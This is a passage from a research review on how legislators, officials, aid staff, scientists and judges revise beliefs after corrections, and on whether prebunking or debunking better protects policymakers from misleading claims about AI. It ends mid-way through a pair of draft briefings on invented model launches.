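How a legislator receives a correction may therefore depend on whether AI has become a partisan issue. If it has, the Danish results give reason for pessimism. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators from 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022. 65% wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no real difference between the parties, and 73% chose the view that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern. The parties did differ over methods, with 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans favoring formal government regulation. Only about 2% of the legislators invited took part, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

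In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) report a similar result from a larger survey. They questioned 524 elected local officials in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and 504 in 2023, after it. Republicans and Democrats had similar expectations about most of AI's effects but disagreed more about policy. Support for regulating AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. Of the officials surveyed, 52% said they didn't feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI.

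So, at least in those years, a legislator could accept a correction about what AI can do without going against their party. But Jacobson and colleagues also studied how four state laws on AI passed between 2019 and 2022, and found that a technical claim can quickly become partisan when it touches on an older dispute.

In Idaho, supporters of a bill on software that assesses defendants before trial first argued that the software could be racially biased. Opponents disputed this. The sponsor then shifted the argument to transparency and dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias, and the bill passed unanimously. In Colorado, debate on a bill about AI in insurance pricing centred on racial discrimination and ended in a party-line vote. A year later, some of the Republicans who had opposed that bill supported another on facial recognition. Six academics had given evidence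 in favour of the facial recognition bill, while none had spoken on the insurance bill, but the two bills also differed in other ways.

So whether a claim about AI is partisan depends on its subject. The claims that a system can pass a medical exam and that it misjudges black defendants are both about how well a system performs, but only the second touches on an old political dispute. Jacobson and colleagues think AI policy has become more contested since 2022, and both surveys are now more than three years old, so the surveys' findings about party agreement may be outdated.

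Politicians can be committed to a belief because of their own promises as well as their party. A minister who has promised an AI tutor in every classroom has a stake in AI tutors working, whatever the opposition thinks. Surveys that compare Republicans with Democrats can't detect this kind of commitment.

### Which differences matter most

Politicians probably keep mistaken beliefs more often because they never look at the correction than because they resist it. Imagine 100 legislators who all hold the same mistaken belief about AI. If 11 of them open the correction, the higher rate in Kalla and Porter's experiments, and a quarter of those reject it, as in Brazil, about 8 will change their minds. About 3 will have rejected the correction, and 89 will never have opened it. With the Brazilian attendance of 38%, about 28 would change their minds. These rates come from different countries and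 subjects, so the calculation is only an illustration. But at either rate, most legislators don't see the correction, so inattention would preserve more mistaken beliefs than resistance even if everyone who saw the correction rejected it.

Among politicians who do look at the evidence, partisan stakes matter. The bias disappeared when the Danish researchers renamed the suppliers A and B. But stakes can't be the whole explanation, because Lee's officials changed their beliefs about issues that also divide the parties.

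The difference in tasks may explain more of the gap between the Danish and American results. Danish councillors had to work out the answer from a table, so they could stop calculating when they reached one they liked. Lee told his officials what the experts had concluded, which is harder to misread. The Danish study also marked answers right or wrong, while the American experiments could record a small shift in view even when a politician stayed on the same side of the argument.

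Politicians can become better informed without agreeing any more than before. In *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized*, Lee, Nyhan and colleagues compared 743 American state and local officials, three-quarters of them elected, with the public on eight factual questions. The officials were more accurate on every question, but those from opposing parties were generally about as far apart as their counterparts in the public. If evidence moves both parties the same distance in the same direction, the gap between them stays the same. No experiment seems to have given politicians the same evidence on the same issue both as raw figures and as a stated conclusion, so the explanation based on the task is a guess, though a reasonable one.

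The results on strength of evidence are more consistent than they first appear. Bergan and his colleagues gave officials better evidence, and the Brazilian mayors put more weight on larger studies, whereas the Danish researchers gave councillors more tables of the same kind. A critic with one good study should therefore lead with it and not add four weaker ones.

The effect of public commitment is the hardest to judge and may matter most for AI. The justification experiment is good evidence that defending an answer makes politicians more biased, but the councillors wrote only three lines to an imaginary opponent about a fictitious supplier. Nobody has tested what happens when a politician has repeated a claim in a speech, built a programme on it and then learns that the claim's author has withdrawn it. Raising such a correction privately, before the politician has had to defend the claim,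 would be sensible. However, this advice is an extrapolation from Danish evidence, and a private correction would lack the public pressure that reduced false statements in Italy.

Nearly all the politicians in these experiments held local or state office, and the Italians were middle-ranking members of parliament. None of the studies sampled ministers as a group. Most measured opinions within minutes of presenting the evidence. None compared correcting overly optimistic beliefs with correcting overly dismissive ones, so it is unknown whether a legislator who has mocked AI for years would find it harder to back down than one who has praised it.

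## How officials, advisers and experts revise their beliefs

Vivalt and Coville (2023) point out in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* that senior policymakers often have no time to read research themselves and may rely on more junior people to summarise it. If an official or adviser misreads a study of AI, even a minister who reads their briefing carefully will be misled.

### How far a new study should move an estimate

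The earlier calculation about the science minister's aide concerned whether a statement was true. Officials also have to judge sizes, such as how much time an AI tool saves. Vivalt and Coville use the standard rule for revising an estimate of this kind:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (new result − old estimate)

k = (old uncertainty)² ÷ [(old uncertainty)² + (uncertainty of the new result)²]

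k is the weight to give the new result, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it outright. The old uncertainty is a standard deviation, and the new result's uncertainty is its standard error.

Suppose an official expects an AI tool to raise her department's output by 10%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, so she is about two-thirds sure that the true figure lies between 5% and 15%. A new study then puts the gain at 2%, which is 8 points lower. She should move her estimate towards the study's figure by a fraction k of that gap. If the study is precise, with a standard error of 2.5 points, k is 25 ÷ (25 + 6.25), or 0.8, and her estimate should fall by 0.8 × 8 points, to 3.6%. If the study is small and its standard error is 10 points, k is 25 ÷ (25 + 100), or 0.2, and her estimate should fall only to 8.4%.

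Someone who neglects precision gives the two studies similar weights, for instance 0.6 and 0.4:

| Standard error of the new result | Correct weight | Correct new estimate | Estimate of someone who neglects precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.8 | 3.6% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 8.4% | 6.8% |

This official ends up too hopeful about AI after the good study and too gloomy after the poor one because she doesn't distinguish well between good and poor studies. Telling her to be more sceptical of AI would make the second error worse.

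Under the same rule, overconfidence slows correction. If the official had started with a standard deviation of 2 instead of 5, the precise study should have moved her only to 6.9%. She could follow the rule perfectly and still be far from the evidence because she was too sure of her initial estimate.

The rule needs adjusting for AI because a study measures only the tools available at the time. If the official thinks that newer tools could easily differ from the tested ones by 5 points in either direction, she should add 5² to the squared uncertainty of the result. The weight on the precise study then drops from 0.8 to 0.44, and her estimate falls to 6.4% instead of 3.6%. If she has reason to think the newer tools are better, she should also raise the study's 2% figure.

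### Officials at the development banks

Vivalt and Coville tested how closely people follow this rule. They surveyed 400 people at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops, at the banks' Washington headquarters and by video call. About a fifth were policymakers (government programme officers, evaluation specialists and mid-level ministry staff). The rest were split almost evenly between researchers and practitioners. The practitioners were mostly operational staff at the banks and aid agencies.

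Each person estimated how much school meals and cash payments to families would each raise school enrolment from 90%. They used sliders to spread probability over a range of possible effects, which showed how sure they were. They then saw invented results from two studies. The researchers randomised whether one of the results was two points better or two points worse than the person had expected, and whether the results came with narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or none. Everyone then set the sliders again.

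Policymakers began with higher expectations than researchers and were more certain of them, although they said they knew less about the programmes. Their average expectations were spread much like the results of 36 real studies of cash payments, so they may have been about right as a group, but individually they were too sure. They tended to revise their expectations further towards the new results than the other two groups, which suggests that their confidence wasn't very firm.

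Good news moved people more than bad news. The odds that someone moved more than halfway towards the new results were about twice as high when the results were better than expected as when they were worse. Vivalt and Coville model this as people misreading a result as slightly better than it is. If the official above misread every result as one point better, she would lower her estimate by 5.6 points, to 4.4%, after the precise study, but raise it by 7.2 points after an equally precise result of 18%. Without the bias, she would move 6.4 points either way.

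The evidence for this bias is reasonable but noisy. Only 55% of the answers implied a weight between 0 and 1, so many people either overshot the new results or moved away from them. Among the answers within that range, the difference in weight between good and bad news was small and could have been due to chance. The three groups didn't differ reliably from one another, but among researchers alone the bias wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero.

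The evidence that people neglect precision is weaker still, because several of the tests were not statistically significant. In another part of the survey, 308 people divided real money between cash payments, school meals and further research. Those who saw wide confidence intervals gave 8.4 percentage points less of the money to cash payments than those who saw narrow ones, so they had noticed the difference.

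Vivalt and Coville simulated a typical respondent reading six new studies to show what effect the two biases could have together. The respondent ended up expecting an effect of 4.5 points, while someone who followed the rule would expect 4.1. The respondent's 95% range for the true effect was 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2, or 31% narrower. The 31% figure was simulated, not directly observed, and would change with different studies or starting beliefs.

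Sample sizes seem easier to use than confidence intervals. Vivalt and Coville tested this on 877 online workers, not officials, who bid tokens for the results of studies of varying precision. For the most precise study, the ideal bid was about 40 tokens. The workers bid 22 when they saw its confidence interval and 26 when they saw the equivalent sample size. For the least precise study, the ideal bid was 5, and they bid 17 with the interval and 15 with the sample size. Sample sizes helped, but the workers were still far too insensitive to precision. They also bid more for a 99% interval than for the 95% interval of the same study, even though the two contain the same information.

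A later experiment suggests that officials care about local advice and evidence at least as much as precision. In *The Evidence-to-Policy Pipeline*, Vivalt (2025) reports that 156 policy professionals chose between programmes that differed in their estimated effect and in the evidence behind them. Practitioners would give up about 5 percentage points of estimated effect to have a margin of error of 1 point instead of 10. Government officials would give up only about 1 point, and the true value could have been zero. But officials would give up about 5 points for a local expert's recommendation and nearly 6 for a study from their own country, although neither estimate is very certain. Preferring local evidence makes sense when programmes work differently in different places. But an AI model is more or less the same everywhere, so a good foreign test of what it can do deserves more weight than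 these preferences might give it.

### What counts as good news about AI

Everyone in Vivalt and Coville's study presumably wanted more children in school. But people disagree about which findings about AI are good news, and the same official may want a system to be highly capable at one task and incapable at another. A bias towards good news could therefore lead to claims that overstate or understate AI's capabilities.

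| What the official wants | Welcome finding | Error if good news counts for too much |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper public services | An AI tool saves caseworkers a lot of time | Overstated claim |
| Secure jobs | AI can't do most of what caseworkers do | Understated claim |
| No help for attackers | A model can't carry out a cyberattack | Understated claim |
| A safe product on the market | A filter blocks nearly all dangerous requests | Overstated claim |

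The last two rows both contain good news about safety, but they lead to opposite errors about capability. An official who readily believes both would make a particularly bad combination of errors, underestimating what the model can do and overestimating the filter meant to contain it.

A finding can also be welcome for one reason and unwelcome for another. An adviser who has warned for years about AI-assisted hacking doesn't want it to happen, but she might still be quick to accept evidence that she was right. Nobody seems to have tested whether people more readily accept evidence of the outcome they want or evidence that they were right. A researcher could start by asking officials, before they see a result, which result they hope for.

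### Confirmation bias among aid staff

Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, surveyed 2,878 professional staff at the World Bank and the UK's Department for International Development (DfID) and found that they misread figures on a political subject much as the Danish councillors did. Both organisations require their staff to be impartial.

Some staff saw results for a skin cream. In one version, 223 people who used the cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 people who didn't use it got better and 21 got worse. The cream's users did worse overall, since 75% of them improved against 84% of the others, but the cream can look effective because 223 is the largest number. Other staff saw the same four numbers presented as results of raising the minimum wage, with the incomes of the poor rising in some places and falling in others. The researchers swapped the column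 labels for half of each group, so that the correct answer varied.

On the skin cream question, 65% answered correctly, compared with 45% on the minimum wage question. Random guessing would have produced 50%, but the obvious shortcuts for reading the table lead to the wrong answer.

Staff also did worse when the answer went against their views on inequality. When the figures showed that the poor had lost out from a higher minimum wage, those who most favoured equal incomes were 6.3 percentage points less likely than neutral staff to see it. When the figures showed that the poor had gained, those who most favoured unequal incomes were 7.2 points less likely than neutral staff to see it. These views made no difference to answers about the skin cream.

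Ideology probably doesn't explain the whole 20-point gap. The minimum-wage question was also longer and harder to picture, since it was about districts rather than patients. Staff with economics degrees got more answers right overall, but their gap between the two questions was about as large as everyone else's.

The wording of a choice mattered even more. Staff chose between a treatment that would certainly save 4,000 of 12,000 people and one with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the question described the outcomes as lives saved, 22% took the gamble, compared with 65% when it described the same outcomes as deaths. The lives-saved version didn't spell out that the other 8,000 would die, which may have affected some answers. Wording might similarly affect advice on whether to replace a proven system with an AI system that could do much better or fail badly.

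### Discussion and decision aids

Banuri and colleagues then tested whether discussing the questions helps. At a retreat for DfID economists, 81 people answered the minimum-wage question and the treatment question alone in the morning. In the afternoon, 39 pairs discussed them and answered again. Accuracy on the minimum-wage question rose by 12%, but the effect of the wording on the treatment choice didn't shrink.

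The researchers think discussion helps when one person can show another the right answer, as in arithmetic, but not when the answer is a matter of preference. That is plausible, but everyone was seeing the questions for the second time, so practice alone could explain the 12%. Random pairing also made correction more likely than it would be in an office, since policy professionals, as Banuri and colleagues remark, are often good at finding sympathetic reviewers. Two AI enthusiasts could easily agree on the same misreading.

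Vivalt and Coville cite several approaches that have had some success with policy professionals. One is the use of decision aids, studied by Toma and Bell, which do part of the calculation or comparison for the reader. Others are training in statistics and presenting pooled results instead of single studies.

Adding two numbers to the minimum-wage table, 75% and 84%, would have spared staff the step that many of them got wrong. A spreadsheet that applies the updating rule could similarly spare an official the calculation when she revises an estimate of what AI can do. She would only have to enter her old estimate, the new result and the uncertainty of each. She could still enter too small an uncertainty for a study she liked, but a colleague could at least see the number and challenge it.

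### Do scientists let go of a finding that fails?

Scientists ought to be good at dropping a discredited result, since they understand the evidence and their profession expects it. McDiarmid (2021) tested this in a doctoral thesis, *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*. A group of 1,096 psychologists, from graduate students upwards, read about published findings and estimated the probability that each effect was real and not trivially small. More than a year later, after many laboratories had repeated the studies, they read the new results and estimated again.

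McDiarmid used each person's own starting belief to calculate what someone who fully trusted the new results should conclude:

| What the new results supported | Average belief before | Average belief after | Belief the calculation supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less confidence | 63% | 28% | 5% |
| More confidence | 68% | 80% | 97% |

The psychologists revised their beliefs a lot in the right direction, but not enough. Doubts about the replications don't fully explain this. Even when they gave a replication the best possible ratings, their belief in the effects that deserved less confidence was still 17%, when it should have been 4%.

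The psychologists changed their minds at least as much as they had predicted they would, and those with a personal stake in a finding showed little sign of resisting the new results. Self-rated experts on confirmation bias and motivated reasoning revised their beliefs no better than the rest, while those who scored higher on intellectual humility did slightly better.

Learning about one's own bias may be more useful than knowing about bias in general. Banuri and colleagues cite research on professional basketball referees, whose bias towards players of their own group disappeared after the press reported it.

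Psychologists revised their beliefs by 60% of the amount they should have when a finding did not hold up, but by only 41% when it did. This suggests that experts can err by believing too little as well as too much. An AI expert could likewise be slow to accept that a system has an ability she had doubted. The two groups of findings differed in other ways, though, and McDiarmid didn't set out to compare them.

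The thesis doesn't quite measure continued influence, because it had no control group of psychologists who had never read the original findings. Researchers' behaviour after a failed replication is less encouraging than their statements. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) examined 228 papers that had failed to replicate and estimated that their citations fell by only 14% on average. Some of the remaining citations must be critical, but most probably are not.

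### Readers of a retracted article

The participants in Tobias Greitemeyer's experiment were psychology students, as Zwaan (2014) notes in *The Undead Findings are Among Us*, although people sometimes cite the experiment as evidence about scientists. Two groups read about research claiming that being physically higher up, for instance after riding an escalator, makes people more helpful, then wrote down how height and helpfulness might be related. One group then learned that the journal had retracted the article because its data were fabricated. These students believed in the link less than the group that never heard of the retraction, but more than a control group that had never read about the research.

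The result is fragile. With 155 students, the difference between the corrected and control groups was barely statistically significant (p = .045). A commenter on Zwaan's post calculated a Bayes factor of about 1, which means the data fit a real difference about as well as no difference.

Students who had thought of more explanations for the link kept more of their belief after the retraction, which suggests that coming up with explanations helps a belief persist. Advisers write explanations as part of their job, so one who has drafted a page on why AI speeds up discovery may find the claim harder to drop than one who only read the headline. Zwaan points out that researchers would probably think of more explanations than students but might also take a retraction more seriously, so it isn't clear which group would give up more of the belief.

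A correction can also work completely. In *Does Exonerating an Accused Researcher Restore the Researcher's Credibility?*, Greitemeyer and Sagioglou (2015) told online participants that a university had demanded the retraction of a researcher's article, and later told them he was innocent. The participants' opinion of him recovered fully. Who gives the correction can matter too. Eriksson and Simpson (2013), in *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings*, found that the public's belief in a finding fell sharply when the failed replication appeared in the same journal and the original authors conceded. The MIT materials study had no such concession, because its author hadn't withdrawn it himself.

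### Judges who must ignore what they know

Judges have more practice than almost anyone at setting information aside, because they often have to rule on whether evidence is admissible and then decide the case as if they had never seen what they excluded. In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski tested 265 sitting American judges on seven kinds of case. Some judges read only the admissible facts, while others also read information they were legally required to disregard.

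Five of the seven kinds of inadmissible information influenced the judges, including a demand made in settlement talks, a private conversation with a lawyer and an alleged rape victim's sexual history. This happened even when the judges had ruled the information inadmissible themselves.

Judges managed to ignore a confession that police had obtained in violation of the right to a lawyer. Bauer (2011), in *Smart people (like smart lawyers) can come up with very good explanations*, reports that 20.7% of judges who knew of the confession convicted, against 17.7% of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. The judges also ignored what a search had turned up when deciding whether the police had good enough grounds for it. Experience can evidently help with some tasks, but it isn't clear why it helped with these two and not the others.

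Unlike a withdrawn claim about AI, excluded evidence is often true. Courts exclude a private conversation with a lawyer to protect the client, even if no one doubts what was said. A judge who can't disregard that conversation fails to follow a rule, but an adviser who relies on fabricated data also gets the facts wrong.

In an experiment described by Wistrich and colleagues, mock jurors apparently found it much easier to ignore worthless evidence than evidence that was merely forbidden. Without a wiretap recording, 24% of the jurors convicted, compared with 79% when the judge admitted the recording. When the judge excluded it because the police had no warrant, 55% still convicted, but when the judge excluded it as inaudible, only 24% did.

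Results from other experiments are less clear, and in at least one a legal explanation didn't help. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, which pooled 48 studies with 8,474 participants, concludes that telling jurors to disregard evidence doesn't eliminate its effect, though giving them a reason may help.

So retractions that show why the evidence is worthless are probably more effective than the experiments on judges suggest. MIT gave no reasons, so the position of an adviser who had relied on the materials study was somewhere between that of someone told to disregard a recording because it was inaudible and that of someone told to disregard it because it was forbidden.

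Courts prefer to keep jurors from hearing inadmissible evidence in the first place, and a policy team can sometimes take the same approach with a withdrawn study. A colleague who never read the study could draft the recommendation from the remaining sources, and the team could compare that draft with the original. Nobody appears to have tested this on policy advice, but it takes little effort, and any differences would show the team where to check for the study's influence.

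## Warning policymakers before a misleading claim arrives

A policy team can't stop a minister from hearing about a big model launch, but it can sometimes warn the minister first. Staff often know the launch date some days ahead and can guess roughly what people will say about it.

Prebunking usually makes people believe fewer misleading claims. It's less clear that it makes them better at telling which claims are misleading. In most direct comparisons, correcting a claim afterwards has worked better than warning people beforehand. None of the prebunking trials cited here included politicians, officials or advisers.

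### How prebunking works

Most prebunking relies on inoculation, an idea psychologists borrowed from vaccines. People see a weak version of a misleading claim so that they can resist the full version later. In their consensus statement, van der Linden and colleagues describe two parts: a warning that someone may try to mislead the audience, and a refutation given in advance. Before an AI launch, an adviser might say, "Next week you may hear that this model can do a lawyer's job because it passed the bar exam. Passing doesn't show that, because the exam leaves out most of what lawyers do."

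Inoculation can target a single claim, as in that example, or a technique that many false claims share, such as frightening people or inventing experts. Preparing people for a single claim only works if the adviser predicts it correctly. Teaching people about a technique prepares them for claims nobody predicted, but they must recognise the technique unaided.

Passive inoculation gives people the counterargument, as a written briefing does, while active inoculation asks them to come up with their own. For example, a chief of staff might ask, "What wouldn't a good exam score tell us?"

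### More doubt or better judgement

Suppose officials hear 40 claims about AI, 20 well supported and 20 not. They accept 16 of the supported claims and 10 of the unsupported ones. Someone then warns them that AI companies exaggerate. On a similar set of claims, they now accept only 6 of the unsupported ones, but also only 12 of the supported ones, so the drop in accepted unsupported claims doesn't by itself show that the warning worked.

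Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on wartime radar operators, separates the two things that may have changed. One is discrimination, and the other is response bias, a general leaning towards accepting or rejecting claims. The usual measures are:

d′ = z(share of supported claims accepted) − z(share of unsupported claims accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of supported claims accepted) + z(share of unsupported claims accepted)]

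Here z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is 0.84. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a higher c means more scepticism. Before the warning, d′ is z(0.8) − z(0.5), or 0.84. The table compares the warning with a lesson in checking what a test measured.

| | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted | Correct judgements out of 40 | d′ | c |
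|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 16 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 26 | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| Warning that companies exaggerate | 12 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 26 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Lesson in checking tests | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 30 | 1.37 | −0.16 |

After the warning, the officials make as many correct judgements as before. They wrongly accept four fewer unsupported claims but wrongly reject four more supported ones, so their ability to tell the two apart (d′) hardly changes. The lesson also makes them slightly stricter, but it mainly improves that ability. In a trial that used only unsupported claims, the warning and the lesson would score equally well.

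Whether general doubt does harm depends on how many of the claims officials hear are supported. If 30 of the next 40 claims were supported, officials who had heard the warning would judge 25 correctly, compared with 29 for officials who had no intervention. If only 10 were supported, they would judge 27 correctly, compared with 23. A blanket warning is therefore defensible for an official who mostly hears vendors' sales pitches, but a bad idea for one whose briefings are mostly sound. The lesson produces better results than no intervention in both cases.

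People seem to need little encouragement to doubt news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 articles with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. Participants told true news from false quite well, but were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true.

### What the trials found

The newest trial measured belief in both true and false claims. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) sorted the persuasion strategies, such as appeals to authority and fear, used in 214,646 fact-checked claims. They then randomly assigned 749 American adults to receive a full briefing on these strategies, part of that briefing, a simple prompt to think about accuracy, or nothing. The full briefing included practice and a reminder that persuasive wording doesn't prove a claim false.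 All participants rated how believable they found 20 claims on a seven-point scale. An AI model had written the false claims.

The full briefing widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points, which could easily be chance. The gap widened more, by 0.42 points, on topics people called unfamiliar, though the confidence interval ran from 0.03 to 0.80. There was almost no gain on familiar topics. Average belief in true claims was almost the same in every group, so the briefing didn't make people more doubtful of claims in general.

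The result for unfamiliar topics is mildly encouraging for AI policy, since about half of the American local officials in the survey described earlier didn't feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI. But participants rated their familiarity after the briefing, which may have affected their ratings. In addition, fewer people finished the strategy briefings (85%, against 92% in the other groups), and those who did may have been keener than the people in the other groups. Guo and colleagues didn't test how long the gain lasted.

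They also tried the briefings on language models. When the briefing explained the strategies without the reminder, Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, and its ratings of false claims didn't fall. With the reminder, it rated true claims higher and false ones lower than it had with no briefing. The researchers didn't detect the same problem in people, but the reminder is only one sentence, so there is little reason to leave it out of a warning.

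*Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) tested a 19-second video about fearmongering on British Instagram users aged 18 to 34. The video was built around a made-up headline linking yoga to cancer. Viewers became better at recognising fearmongering, and the effect was still there five months later, which is unusually long. They were also more likely to click a link to learn more. The researchers assigned people to groups by birth month because Instagram's advertising tools don't allow proper random assignment. Someone who can recognise fearmongering may still be unable to tell whether a claim is false, because a frightening claim can be true.

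Other results are weaker. In an exploratory analysis, *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* found that an accuracy-focused inoculation made people slightly better at judging false statements in favour of delaying climate action (by 0.11 standard deviations). It made no meaningful difference to how well they judged false statements in favour of climate action, or true statements on either side.

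Pooled results look better. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation*, a preprint covering 40 studies and 85,373 people, reports that inoculation lowered the credibility of misleading content by 0.35 standard deviations and willingness to share it by 0.23. These effects are useful, but the analysis covered only misleading content, so it can't distinguish the warning in the table from the lesson. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, an older analysis of 42 studies, also covered real information. It found that inoculation lowered the credibility of misinformation by 0.36 standard deviations and raised that of real information by 0.20, but other researchers have since published concerns about its methods.

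The effects may not last without reminders. *Rethinking misinformation through plausibility estimation and confidence calibration* describes short-term effects as reliable in the laboratory and longer-term effects as highly dependent on reinforcement. An effect that lasts five months after one short video is well outside that pattern, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone plans around it. For a briefing about a launch the following week, a short-lived effect may be enough.

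### The dispute over discrimination

Critics have argued since 2023 that prebunking mostly makes people more sceptical. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* describes how Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham re-analysed studies by proponents of inoculation. Those studies had reported that people caught more false stories after inoculation. When Modirrousta-Galian and Higham also counted the true stories that people rejected, they found that people were more sceptical after inoculation but no better at telling true stories from false ones. A separate team collected new data a year later and found the same thing.

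*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), a reply from defenders of inoculation, re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people. The original critique had covered eight studies. Inoculation games and videos consistently improved people's ability to tell reliable information from misinformation, without making them generally more sceptical or more credulous.

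Stafford finds this fairly persuasive but is concerned that all 33 experiments came from the proponents' own research group. If the group's false headlines tended to have obvious marks of manipulation, people could learn to spot those marks without getting better at judging the subtler claims they meet in everyday life. Thirty-three experiments with this same flaw wouldn't be much stronger evidence than one. The concern applies with some force to AI, where misleading claims often draw too broad a conclusion from an accurate test score.

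A rival preprint, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, reached the critics' conclusion from 30 experiments with 30,530 people. Inoculation and media literacy training made people stricter in judging information, but no better at telling true from false. Paying people for correct answers did make them better at it, which suggests that some people normally judge less carefully than they could. The finding on inoculation is weaker than the total sample implies, because only 729 people in the main analysis and 2,711 in an extended one had received inoculation, according to the preprint's supplement.

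So the defenders have far more data on inoculation itself, but the critics' data are more independent. Pfänder and Altay, who have been working on a separate analysis of misinformation interventions in general, said in their June 2025 slides, *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, that it was not yet clear whether such interventions improve discrimination or just make people more sceptical. On balance, inoculation probably improves discrimination for the kinds of headline its developers use. But the defenders' result covers games and videos, so it doesn't settle whether a written memo to a minister would have the same effect.

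Policy staff who ask a chatbot to screen claims for them could run into the same problem. *Beyond Belief* (2026) tested warnings on three fairly small language models and found that most warnings increased the models' strictness more than their discrimination. On one model, several kinds of warning raised c by about 0.3 and left discrimination almost unchanged. Some warnings helped, including a plain one on another model. A larger model might respond differently, but anyone who adds "be sceptical of hype" to a prompt should check whether the model also starts rejecting true claims.

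### Before, during or after

*Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021) found that correcting people after they read a headline worked better than warning them beforehand, even though a warning might seem likely to stop the false belief from forming. Across two experiments, 2,683 people rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false headlines. Some saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some alongside it and some just after. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

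| When the tag appeared | Change in misjudged headlines after a week, compared with no tag |
|---|---|
| Before the headline | 6.6% more in one experiment, 5.7% fewer in the other |
| With the headline | 8.6% fewer |
| After the headline | 25.3% fewer |

Brashier and colleagues think that a tag shown after a judgement works as feedback, which people remember. The result fits better with people storing both the claim and the correction and then forgetting the correction than with people refusing to change their minds. If refusal were the main reason corrected claims survived, tags shown beforehand should have done best, because people would not yet have made a judgement to change.

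The experiment was a hard test for prebunking, though, because the tag contained no weakened example and no reason, so it barely counted as inoculation. A minister who reads "false" before a headline learns much less than one who reads why an exam score can't support the conclusion.

Later experiments used fuller messages, and correction still worked better than advance warning. *Timing Matters* (2026) reports one laboratory and three online experiments with 3,066 people, on subjects including the war in Ukraine. According to *What Really Works Against Disinformation?*, a summary by Prague University of Economics and Business, one of the universities involved, factual correction worked more reliably and for longer than advance warning alone. But correction also made people somewhat less trusting of true statements, so debunking, like prebunking, risks creating general doubt.

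*Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks* compared warnings given before a false claim (prebunks) with corrections given after it (debunks) among 5,228 people in Germany, Greece, Ireland and Poland. Both made people less vulnerable to false claims about climate change or COVID-19, and debunks worked slightly better. But the prebunks warned of misleading strategies in general, while the debunks refuted the particular claims. According to AlphaGalileo's *Misinformation and disinformation*, the researchers guess that this explains the gap, since a general warning can seem less relevant and more manipulative. The study therefore can't show whether the timing or the specific evidence made the difference.

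Research on conspiracy theories hints that specific evidence matters. *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs* pooled 56 samples and found a small average effect of 0.16 standard deviations, with large differences between interventions. According to PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, checking particular dates, timelines and numbers tended to work better than promoting general scepticism.

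If staff can only do one thing, they should probably wait and correct the claim. The reason to also warn a minister beforehand is that the minister may comment on a launch within hours, a situation these experiments didn't include. The Danish evidence on politicians who had to justify their answers suggests that a claim could be harder to correct once the minister has defended it.

### Why a general lesson about hype is risky

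A prebunking course whose examples are all mistaken claims about AI, such as the withdrawn materials study and the re-scored bar exam, could lead officials to dismiss the next impressive claim even if it is true.

Teaching officials to distrust persuasive techniques has a similar drawback, because sound warnings can use them too. About 65% of the claims that Guo and colleagues studied appealed to authority and 30% to fear. A sound warning that a new model could help people attack hospitals would also, rightly, cite experts and frighten its readers.

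It is more useful to teach an error that mistaken claims about AI often share, which is drawing a broad conclusion from a narrow result. People take an exam score as proof that a system can do a job, or one disappointing product, such as GPT-5, as proof that progress has stopped. Officials can catch both errors by asking what was measured, on which system, and compared with what. Asking these questions of pessimistic headlines as readily as of press releases gives them practice in telling true claims from false ones. This is an inference from the research, since no trial cited here has tested such a lesson. A trial would need to include true and false claims, both optimistic and pessimistic.

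### Two draft briefings

Both briefings below are for invented releases. Each predicts a particular claim, explains why the evidence won't support it, and describes what better evidence would look like.

The developer in this case may oversell its model:

> **Thursday's model launch**
>
> A developer is releasing a new model on Thursday, and you may hear that it can replace benefits caseworkers because it scored 95% on a test of benefit rules. The score may well be right, but it won't show that the model can replace them. The test supplies a complete file and has one correct answer, while caseworkers spend much of their time finding out what the file leaves out. The model could still be a big step forward, and a confident sales pitch doesn't make the claim false. Better evidence would be a trial on real cases, run by someone other than the developer, that compares the model with caseworkers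 and counts the serious mistakes. If there is one, we should take it seriously. We'll send you a page on the results on Monday.

In this case, people may read too much into a weak release:

> **Tuesday's model launch**
>
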